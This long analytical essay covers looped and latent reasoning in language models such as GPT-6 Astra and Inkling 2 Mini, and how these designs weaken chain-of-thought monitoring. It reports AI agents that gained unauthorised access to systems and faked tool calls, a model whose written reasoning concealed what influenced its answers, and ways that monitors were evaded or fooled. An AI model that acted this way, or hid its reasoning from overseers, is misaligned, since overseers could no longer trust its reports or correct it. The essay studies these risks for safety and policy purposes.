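*Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, by Fabien Roger, sets a threshold for a prediction market. An AI counts as relying on text only if information never travels through more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through something like words. Roger counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, with two for each attention block and two for each feed-forward block. GPT-3 has about 400 per pass, so it could run about 250 passes in a row without text before crossing the threshold.

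These operations are much larger units than Redwood's gates. The 60-layer model performs 240 of them per pass, so Roger's threshold would be about 2 million on Redwood's scale. Two loops are far below that threshold, while 1,000 continuous thoughts exceed it. Even the lower threshold of 10,000 operations would allow 41 loops.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks limits like these are far too high. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his account of asking experts in circuit complexity, who agreed that limiting a circuit's depth helps only if the limit is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

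The shortcut for the lookup puzzle doubles a network's reach with each round. If a round took four layers and the network had room for all the results, 60 layers could cover 2¹⁵ = 32,768 lookups, and 120 layers about a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows similar growth for finite-state machines and paths in graphs.

Planning in a Markov decision process means choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve this problem in general. But their result is about problems that grow without limit, so a developer can't use it to determine whether a depth of 5,000 is enough to plan something small, such as slipping one weak line into a security check. There is no agreed threshold for depth, and *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold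 taboos* compares the situation to a speed limit without a number.

### From depth to ability

Another way to choose a limit is to measure what models of different depths can do without writing. In *Think Fast* (June 2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues gave models tasks that take people a known amount of time, did not let the models write out their reasoning, and fitted a curve of success rate against human time. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives GPT-5.5 a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, which Astra appears to have done in 2026.

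In their experiments on open-weight models, the horizon doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If that relationship held generally, the horizon would grow as the number of layers to the power log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6, so doubling the layers would make it about six times as long. That would support Irving, because doubling the depth seems like a small change compared with a threshold of 100,000 operations.

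The post on Astra's architecture, whose author worked on *Think Fast*, warns that these experiments had several confounders and that the team is not very confident in the precise number. Deeper open models also tend to be larger and newer, which could lengthen their horizons regardless of depth. Redwood adds that a model may perform below its ability when it can't write out its reasoning, and that training it to do better without writing might give it abilities it didn't have before.

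That post's author also expects loops to lengthen the horizon more slowly than new layers do, because loops reuse the same weights. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, hidden states from successive loops resembled each other more than those from successive layers of an ordinary model of matched depth, which suggests that each loop adds less that is new. Schwethelm and colleagues estimate that running a block twice is equivalent to 1.38 blocks. As a rough guide, if this applied to hidden reasoning, a second loop would multiply the horizon by about 2.3, while doubling the layers would multiply it by six. But loops can do better than layers when a task repeats the same step. In the Ouro team's nested arithmetic, three layers run four times beat 12 separate layers.

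Evading a monitor may depend less on a model's depth than solving these puzzles does. Joey Yudelson used the same time-horizon data to estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents try to carry out a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size, layer count or total depth. They found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. Within one family of models, however, increasing the number of loops did make monitoring harder on some of the tasks designed to stress it.

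## Tests on released models: GPT-6 Astra and Inkling 2 Mini

OpenAI has not published the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders have had to estimate its depth from press reports, remarks by staff and tests of how the model behaves. In November 2026, Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, released the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model, and said how many times its layers run.

### What is known about Astra's architecture

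On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), only part of the model is looped. OpenAI researchers who criticised the report said that the company had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Their comments come close to confirming the report, but this rests on a journalist's paraphrase. Kahn also writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. This isn't true of Astra, which writes chains of thought that OpenAI's monitors read.

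OpenAI's public statement was narrower. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit this description. The statement also doesn't limit the number of loops. If GPT-4 had 60 layers, for example, a new model could reach 120 by running 60 layers twice, or by running 30 layers once and a block of 10 others nine times.

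OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed more since then. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. The loop count is unknown, as is whether it varies between tokens. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained Astra with many loops and released it with few, and suggests that the company could increase the loop count under competitive pressure.

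### How much a monitor can catch

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability. In the tests, Astra performs a task and a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the prompt includes a hint, and the monitor must determine whether it changed Astra's answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps Astra took to solve a problem or determine whether it cheated on a coding task.

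The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, at similar lengths of output:

| What the monitor receives | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
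| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from Astra writing shorter chains, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some chains are empty or nearly so. In several tests the gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much as its predecessor, but in two it did not. In one of those two, a set of health questions, added information shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that information. Longer chains would not solve this problem, because the influence doesn't appear in the text.

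The higher scores for actions partly reflect a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In one sabotage test, however, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding what it had done. OpenAI also attributes some differences to mistakes by the monitor or the grader.

When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. If so, a scheming model would still have to write down any sufficiently hard plan. But Astra's failure to hide such reasoning in tests doesn't prove that it can't, and the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning is growing.

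OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. In one of the company's main comparisons, which replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating reasoning could receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

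### Doing more without writing

OpenAI also tested Astra with its written reasoning turned off, a setting the company has no current plans to offer customers. In this mode, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. These tasks matter because the model can't move its reasoning into tool calls or a longer reply.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, estimated that the no-CoT time horizon may have grown about tenfold. If it grew from the 3.0 minutes estimated for GPT-5.5, Astra would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about half an hour. Contamination could make AISI's estimate too high. If Astra saw the test questions or close copies during training, it could recall some answers instead of working them out.

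A model with a longer no-CoT horizon can complete more complicated misbehaviour before it has to write out any reasoning. Until then, a monitor can check only the model's actions. OpenAI notes that actions are often enough to catch plainly destructive behaviour, but not to distinguish deliberate underperformance from genuine failure.

### Controlling the written reasoning

Even when a model does write its reasoning, a monitor can trust the text less if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI measures this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain relevant words. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction this often:

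| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented leading models' low control over their chains of thought as reassuring for safety, but Astra weakened that reassurance within six months.

One task in the system card asks for a physics calculation in alternating capital and small letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain of thought discussing the instruction and then broke it. Astra complied from the first word as it worked through the calculation. A person can still follow that calculation, so the example shows control over the form of the reasoning, not its content. An instruction to avoid relevant words is closer to what a scheming model would need, and Astra improved on all eight types of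 instruction.

### The dispute over the cause

Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, can do more without them, and has more control over their wording. These changes may have different causes, and part of the public dispute comes from treating them as a single change.

Pachocki has said that chain-of-thought monitoring is "trending in a negative direction" for reasons that do not depend on architecture. The system card says that OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the rise in control. Control grew especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and it correlated with no-CoT ability. OpenAI is also fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the wording of the chains of thought. But its claim about architecture covers only control, so looping may still have helped Astra reason without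 writing.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026) studied two stand-ins for monitorability, the ability to reason without a written chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and control over the chain of thought. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architectural changes improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

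The perplexity finding suggests that monitorability would fall even if no developer used loops. Lowering perplexity, which means predicting text better, is a central aim of pretraining, and Draganover's post collects evidence that each improvement tends to bring more no-CoT ability. One likely reason is that the next word of a text often depends on reasoning that its author never wrote down, so a model that predicts such words well has learned to do some of that reasoning inside its forward passes. The post also argues that architectures such as Astra's reported one can add to no-CoT ability.

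Redwood Research finds the evidence consistent with an architectural cause. A looped model should do more reasoning per token and so write less, as Astra does, but a larger or better-trained model without loops could do the same. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, disagreed publicly with Pachocki, although Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the people arguing had together signed the 2025 position paper on monitorability.

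Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but doubts that looping is why it writes less. He attributes most of Astra's ability to better training and data, and argues that more capable models write less because they make fewer false starts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, needs about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to perform similarly, yet few people worry that Sol is much less interpretable. Astra uses fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but not at every setting.

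Raschka is right that shorter reasoning is not in itself a sign of looping. But the argument is a weaker reason not to worry, because a monitor has less to read whatever shortened the text. Greater capability and looping could also both be involved, since loops are one way to make a model more capable per token. The argument also doesn't cover the health questions, where Astra's chains remained less informative at equal length.

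In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the problem extends beyond Astra. Several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the report. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to. AISI adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading that reasoning. A trend across many models would suggest shared causes, such as better pretraining. But developers of closed models seldom publish enough about their designs for outsiders to compare looped models with the rest.

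### Inkling 2 Mini

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 26.4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop with about 20 gigabytes of free memory. Its middle 12 layers run three times for every token and its other 12 run once, so each token passes through 12 + 12 × 3 = 48 layers. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model uses 3.4 billion of its weights for each token, or 5.4 billion counting the repeats.

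Inkling 2 Mini scored 48.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering by AI agents, and 46.5% on the Vals Index. Thinking Machines says both are the highest scores for any open model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, Inkling scored about the same as other models of its size. This fits earlier experiments in which looping let small networks take more steps but not store more facts. The model makes up for some of its gap in knowledge by searching the web.

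Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares it with Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary open model that reached the same score on the tester's general index:

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 20 | 20 |
| Weights used per token | 5.4 billion, counting repeats | 27 billion |
| Output tokens per task | About 152,000 | About 110,000 |
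| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen, but this comparison doesn't test Thinking Machines' claim that looping leads to the right answer in fewer tokens. That claim is about the effect of adding loops to a given model. Qwen uses five times as many weights for each token, so it should need fewer tokens.

The table doesn't show that loops reduced Inkling's compute either. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen used about 2.8 times as much compute as Inkling, roughly measured as active parameters times tokens. But Qwen runs all its weights for every token, while Inkling's router picks a few experts, and that alone saves a lot of compute. Gemma 4 26B A4B would be a closer match because it is a mixture-of-experts model of almost the same size without loops. Inkling beats it on DeepSWE, but the two companies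 trained their models differently, so the lead can't be attributed to loops alone.

### Changing only the number of loops

The company also released a research version of the model that can run with different numbers of loops. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the effects of everything OpenAI changed between them, possibly including the training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the architecture. With the research model, a tester can keep the weights and questions the same and change only the loop count. Thinking Machines did this and found:

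| Measure | Effect of more loops |
|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon | Rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three |
| A benchmark of serial reasoning | Kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training |
| Tests on long documents | Improved |
| Tests of factual knowledge | Did not improve |
| Chain of thought | Became shorter but stayed legible |
| Tests of sabotage by agents | No upward trend |

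OpenAI traced most of Astra's loss of monitorability to shorter chains, and in this experiment loops alone shortened the chains. Looping could therefore have contributed to that loss, even if Raschka is right that greater capability generally shortens reasoning. A short chain can be clear and still omit a step that the model took in its loops.

The sabotage result is mildly reassuring and broadly agrees with the earlier comparison by Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang. But a model this small may be poor at sabotage at any loop count, so the tests may have had little chance of detecting an effect. A larger looped model could use the same extra depth to plan more capably.

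Unlike Ouro, the research version of Inkling kept improving well past the number of loops it was trained with, at least on the serial reasoning benchmark. Its operator could therefore deepen its hidden reasoning without retraining it, which supports the worry that hidden reasoning could be turned up like a dial. Whether OpenAI could do the same with Astra depends on how it trained the model, which it has not disclosed.

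However, the research model may do worse with one pass than a model designed for one, because it learned to use several loops. The gain from 16 to 37 seconds would then overstate the benefit of looping. The experiment isolates the effect of changing the number of loops, which is what matters once a looped model is in use.

Because Inkling 2 Mini's weights are public, outside researchers can check the company's conclusions. They can decode the model's state after each loop, as others have done with Huginn, or run interventions to see which loops affect the answer. Only OpenAI and testers it gives access to can do this with Astra.

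The measured horizon also allows a rough check on how much looping could explain in Astra. Going from one pass to three doubles the number of layers each token passes through, from 24 to 48, assuming that the research model repeats the same layers as Inkling 2 Mini. If a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one, the relationship that Gould and colleagues found between layers and time horizon would predict a horizon about six times as long, or roughly 100 seconds. If running a block three times is worth only 3^0.46 ≈ 1.66 blocks, as Schwethelm and colleagues' estimate implies, the effective depth grows by a factor of

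(12 + 12 × 1.66) / 24 ≈ 1.33,

and the predicted horizon is 16 × 1.33^2.6 ≈ 34 seconds. Thinking Machines measured 37.

The same reasoning gave the earlier estimate of a 2.3-fold gain from running all of a model's layers twice, far less than the tenfold rise that AISI estimated for Astra. That would leave a factor of about four for other causes, such as better pretraining or contaminated tests. This comparison relies on figures published as uncertain, and it assumes that a model with a horizon of seconds is a guide to one with a horizon of many minutes. OpenAI hasn't said how deep GPT-5.6 Sol is. If it is much shallower than GPT-4, the increase in depth from Sol to Astra could be more than twofold, and architecture could account for more of the rise.

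## What developers say and do about adopting latent reasoning

The looped models that companies released openly in 2026 run their repeated layers two or three times. Astra's loop count is unknown, and no company is known to sell a model that feeds continuous thoughts from one token to the next. Whether hidden reasoning stays this short depends on what developers gain by extending it and whether anything besides engineering difficulties holds them back.

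### The commercial case

Loops most reliably save storage, and Hashim describes the motive as getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. The saving matters most when a model serves one person on a laptop. It matters less in a data centre that handles many long conversations at once, because attention caches fill much of the memory there and loops usually enlarge them. The case for saving computation is weaker, since at small scale an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same depth did about as well as a looped one.

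Loops may also shorten a model's output, as they did in Thinking Machines' tests. Customers wait for every token, and the developer pays for the forward pass that produces it, so a model that needs fewer tokens can be cheaper to run even if each token costs more.

*13 Arguments* suggests that changes in how developers divide their computing budgets give them another incentive to adopt continuous thoughts. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much on pretraining as on the training that follows it, but xAI's announcement of its Grok 4 model implied roughly equal amounts. Later training usually rewards a whole answer, so a model that passes states from token to token should be at less of a disadvantage there than in pretraining. Experiments with reinforcement learning over latent states have not yet shown this benefit.

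### Obstacles since 2025

*13 Arguments*, written in 2025 at the research group Aether, gives six reasons to expect a move to neuralese and seven to doubt it. Events have overtaken some of the doubts, though mostly for loops:

| Reason for doubt in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No such model works at scale | Untrue of loops, which Z.ai uses in a model with 750 billion parameters. No developer has disclosed a large model with continuous thoughts |
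| A working design would differ drastically from a transformer | Untrue of loops. Z.ai added one to a transformer it had already pretrained |
| Recurrence prevents parallel training | Loops avoid this problem. The full-bandwidth transformer cut the cost to about 50% more computation, at a billion parameters |
| Vectors have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from | Loops learn from ordinary text. Most continuous-thought methods still start from written solutions |
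| Deeper passes slow training | Still applies |
| Developers and customers value readable reasoning | Still applies, and looped models still write some |

The post's threshold for neuralese is 10,000 serial operations per token. By its count, Inkling 2 Mini does about 240, so the post's main question remains open.

The time that extra depth adds to training matters because developers rarely let a run last more than six months. If a loop doubles the time each training step takes, only half as many steps fit in the run. Larger batches can make up for this, as they did for Loopie, but past a certain size each extra example in a batch adds little.

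Unstable training and uneven batches also encourage developers to use a small, fixed number of loops. For now, these problems probably limit hidden reasoning more than any rule does. They may not last, since Loop-μP has already kept training stable at eight loops.

Readable reasoning also has practical uses that vectors lack. Customers use it to see why a prompt failed, and developers use it to build misuse filters. One reply to *13 Arguments* adds that a model can reread a written solution, find its own mistake, insert a correction and continue from there, and that the developer can then train on the improved version. It is unclear whether a model could review its own vectors this way.

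### How far to rely on OpenAI's account

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how alignment training carries over to new situations. This depends on rewarding only the outcome of reasoning, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly because showing it would have put pressure on the company to train it to look presentable.

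Five days after the report that Astra uses looping, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", and gave three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing.

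Pachocki hopes to recover some ground by combining written reasoning with monitors that read a network's internal states. The essay does not discuss looping.

A company gains little by admitting that its main safety check is weakening, so the admission is more credible than a reassurance would be. Its explanation deserves more caution, because the causes it gives affect every developer and none is a choice of architecture. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without written steps. This is compatible with Pachocki's September remark that the decline has "reasons not contingent on architecture changes", since architecture can worsen a decline that would happen anyway. The September remark therefore does not rule out a role for architecture.

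Claims also differ in whether anyone outside the company can test them:

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | No, because OpenAI has published neither depth |
| OpenAI: architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning | No, because this would take access to OpenAI's training experiments |
| Z.ai: GLM-5.4 performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters | Not from the announcement, which gives no benchmark scores for the model |
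| Thinking Machines: more loops did not make its research model better at sabotage | Yes, because the company released the model |

### The fear of more loops

Most critics of Astra worried less about its present depth than about what would come next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", though he accepted that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. The biggest concern was that it would naturally lead to models that reason almost entirely in latent space. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, warned that OpenAI would have "the option to massively increase the recurrence". Alex Mallen, another safety researcher, added that abandoning such models would be expensive once companies depended on them.

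Greenblatt's example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026, *Suspicious Minds*). Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. The agents had also faked tool calls in their transcripts. Greenblatt argued that, with extensive latent reasoning, they could have worked out a consistent false story without leaving any sign of the planning.

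Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, first reacted to the report with alarm. After Pachocki's statement about depth, Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for keeping depth low, but he still saw a race to the bottom and urged Pachocki to set up an industry-wide standard. The statement changed the estimate of how bad Astra was, but there was still reason to expect deeper successors.

### Whether readable reasoning is worth defending

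Some people at OpenAI doubt that written reasoning deserves this much protection. Joshua Achiam thought past efforts to preserve it were worthwhile, but he called written reasoning "a fundamentally unsound basis for safety" and predicted that any strategy that depends on keeping it legible would eventually fail. Another employee, who posts as "roon", expected monitors that read a model's internal states to match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year, but stressed that this was not the company's position.

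Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that the eventual failure of existing methods is "not a good reason to break them preemptively" when they are useful and have no long-term replacement. Shavit also pointed to research, much of it by OpenAI, on measuring how far written reasoning can be trusted. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called written reasoning "our best current tool for safety & interpretability". Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared a slide towards a large number of loops.

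The disagreement is about when reading a model's internal states could replace reading its written reasoning. Greenblatt expected no strong, working method of reading internal states within a year, and noted that such methods could overtake written reasoning simply because written reasoning had become worthless. The published evidence so far favours Greenblatt's view, since natural language autoencoders still invent details and appear untested on latent reasoning models.

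*Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* argues that developers might be able to shape hidden reasoning more precisely than written reasoning, because training can send a correction back through a chain of vectors but not through sampled words. A reply points out that the decision to think for one more step is still all-or-nothing, and that ordinary reinforcement learning already adjusts the probability of each written token. Redwood sees danger in correcting the vectors directly, because it could give the intermediate states meanings that no person would recognise.

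### AI 2027 and events

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain adopts latent reasoning in March 2027. It gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory", which combines continuous thoughts with long-term memories stored as vectors. Many agents share some of these memories. The authors explained that leading companies had not done this because the gain was small compared with the loss of parallel training. They forecast that research would increase the gain and reduce the loss by April 2027.

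After the report about Astra, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, said that events were moving faster than it had described. That is true only of the first use of recurrence in a leading model, which came about six months earlier than in the scenario. Astra's loops reportedly run within one token, not across tokens as in the scenario. The full-bandwidth transformer is much closer to the scenario's design, but it has only a billion parameters. Larsen later said the news was less bad because the increase in hidden depth seemed minor.

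The authors also described two other routes to the same result, both of which a forecast that tracks only architecture would miss. Models might learn an efficient artificial language, as they do on a small scale in IBM's abstract chain of thought. Or developers might routinely train written reasoning to look good, which could teach models to pass hidden messages in harmless-looking text. Anthropic has accidentally applied this kind of pressure more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

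### A ban on recurrence or a limit on depth

Some safety researchers who want a rule would ban all recurrence in hidden states, as the categorical sense of neuralese implies, while others would limit depth, as the threshold sense implies.

The argument for limiting depth instead of banning loops is that looping itself doesn't make a model harder to monitor. A 128-layer model looped eight times should be about as hard to follow as an ordinary 1,024-layer model, because both apply the same number of layers. A ban on loops would also prohibit Inkling 2 Mini, which applies 48 layers per token, while allowing the deeper Qwen3-235B-A22B, which applies 94.

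Supporters of a ban answer that a limit needs an obvious place to stop. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear weapons. A rule against any nuclear use is easier to agree on and enforce than a limit on explosive power, because countries could argue endlessly over where to set that limit. This holds even though a limit on power might seem more logical, since the smallest nuclear bombs are weaker than the largest conventional ones. Ordinary models also gain layers slowly, so exempting extra layers weakens the ban only slightly.

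A depth limit based on current models would be loose. Redwood Research says that no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000 on its scale, and it doubts that any closed one has more than twice that. A limit of 34,000 would still let the 60-layer model in the earlier calculation, with a depth of 4,920, run its whole stack six times. Sports regulators combine a ban with numerical limits. They forbid doping itself and use the limits only to detect it, so an athlete who passes every test can still be guilty.

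Whether OpenAI has already broken the rule depends on whether the rule is a depth limit or a ban. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher there, said in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that a move to architectures with more sophisticated latent reasoning was "probably most worrying" among the threats to monitoring. After the Astra report, he wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be among the darkest in AI, but that "this day is not today". That can be true under a depth limit, but a looped Astra would break a ban, which is why some researchers spoke of crossing the Rubicon.

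### Testing the model instead

A third proposal applies regardless of a model's architecture. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger suggests that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. Testers would first try hard to bring out the model's best performance, for example by training it on sabotage tasks. The monitor could use any interpretability method the company uses in practice. A company that didn't meet this standard could improve its monitor or undo the change that caused the problem. Hubinger would start with a joint statement or a transparency measure.

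One objection is that the company would then be having the argument after it had spent heavily on a model it wanted to use. Reversing the choice of architecture means repeating the training run, so the company would be tempted to patch the model and declare it fixed. Sabotage tests also cover only the behaviours that testers think to look for, while a readable chain of thought can reveal others.

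The same reply warns that the evidence may come too late. If the task length a model can handle without writing out its steps started at three minutes, doubled with each ordinary generation and grew 2.5-fold with each looped one, the first generations would reach 6 and 7.5 minutes, too close for current measurements to tell apart. By the third, they would reach 24 and 47 minutes, but the company might be too committed to looping to turn back. Hubinger thinks it would still be easier to stop a design with clear evidence against it than on suspicion.

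Companies seem to differ in how much they depend on readable reasoning. Hubinger says the most important argument in companies' risk reports relies heavily on it. Redwood Research wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, and that preserving it had therefore not been a top priority for the company.

### Disclosure and commitments

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, leaves the question of a ban open and asks companies for information:

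1. They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and say whether agents exchange hidden states or share memories stored as vectors.
2. They would publish evidence on how architecture and training affect monitoring. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings.
3. They would publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning, including the test results that would justify using one and how the company weighs performance against monitoring.

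The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood reasons that a company can abandon a design more easily before scaling it up. Companies could also report whether a new method improves what models can do without written reasoning unusually fast compared with their overall ability.

Achiam had objected that publishing technical methods helps competitors catch up. Redwood's plan partly addresses this objection, because the verifiers would not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to alert them to false statements. This makes the plan more acceptable to companies but leaves the public dependent on what employees know and are willing to say.

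OpenAI makes its firmest commitment in the Astra system card, where it says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The card does not specify the limit, and OpenAI could exceed it if it judged some other evidence good enough, so for now this is an intention that outsiders can't hold the company to. Pachocki's essay goes further in principle, calling for widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and for voluntary slowdowns until those exist.

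No joint commitment, outside audit or law specifically on opaque depth appears to have followed by early December 2026. In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring, but the request was not binding. The lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) on the day Astra came out. They warned of agents that schemed to cheat tests and hacked companies, dangers that do not depend on any particular architecture. In November, O'Keefe and Winter were still arguing that capability gains must not come at the expense of scrutability.

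Thinking Machines has come closest to the disclosure Redwood wants by publishing tests of Inkling 2 Mini at different loop counts. But those tests cover one small, finished model, and Redwood's proposal mainly concerns large prototypes that companies have not released.

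## What adoption does to the argument that scheming must show in text

Whether companies should give up performance to keep reasoning readable depends on how well readable reasoning protects against a scheming model. The argument that it does protect has four premises:

1. Effective scheming needs long chains of dependent reasoning.
2. Current transformers can carry such chains only through text.
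3. The text means what it appears to mean.
4. Someone reads it.

If all four claims hold, a model can't work out a serious deception without writing the plan where its overseers will see it. Latent reasoning bears most directly on the claim that only text can carry long chains of reasoning, but it can also make the remaining text less informative and take more work to read.

### The argument at its strongest

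Korbak and colleagues argue that a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection to copy its own weights out of a company's servers or secretly sabotage research. They argue that long planning has to pass through written tokens, so current models have the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and people can understand it by default.

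The architecture guarantees only that a model writes out its steps. People can understand those steps because models learn from human text to use words roughly as people do, but a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues add that training usually rewards only the final answer, so the steps can contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

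How far a monitor can trust a clean-looking chain of thought depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning from necessity, because it can't do the task otherwise, or from propensity, because it tends to think aloud. Suppose a coding agent decides to weaken a security check. The decision may take a single step, but a model with a propensity to think aloud might still write that it is loosening the check to get in later. Finding out which of several hundred checks nobody reviews may take dozens of dependent steps, and a transformer has to write some of them down. A training penalty on long reasoning, or the knowledge that a monitor is reading, could end the habit of thinking aloud, and the remark about getting in later would disappear. The model would still have to write notes on the search for the search to succeed.

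In early 2026 the evidence favoured the argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from architectural information that none of them could do long serial reasoning outside the chain of thought. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. One person's working habits can't show how little a model would need to write, but the exercise did directly test planning against real monitors.

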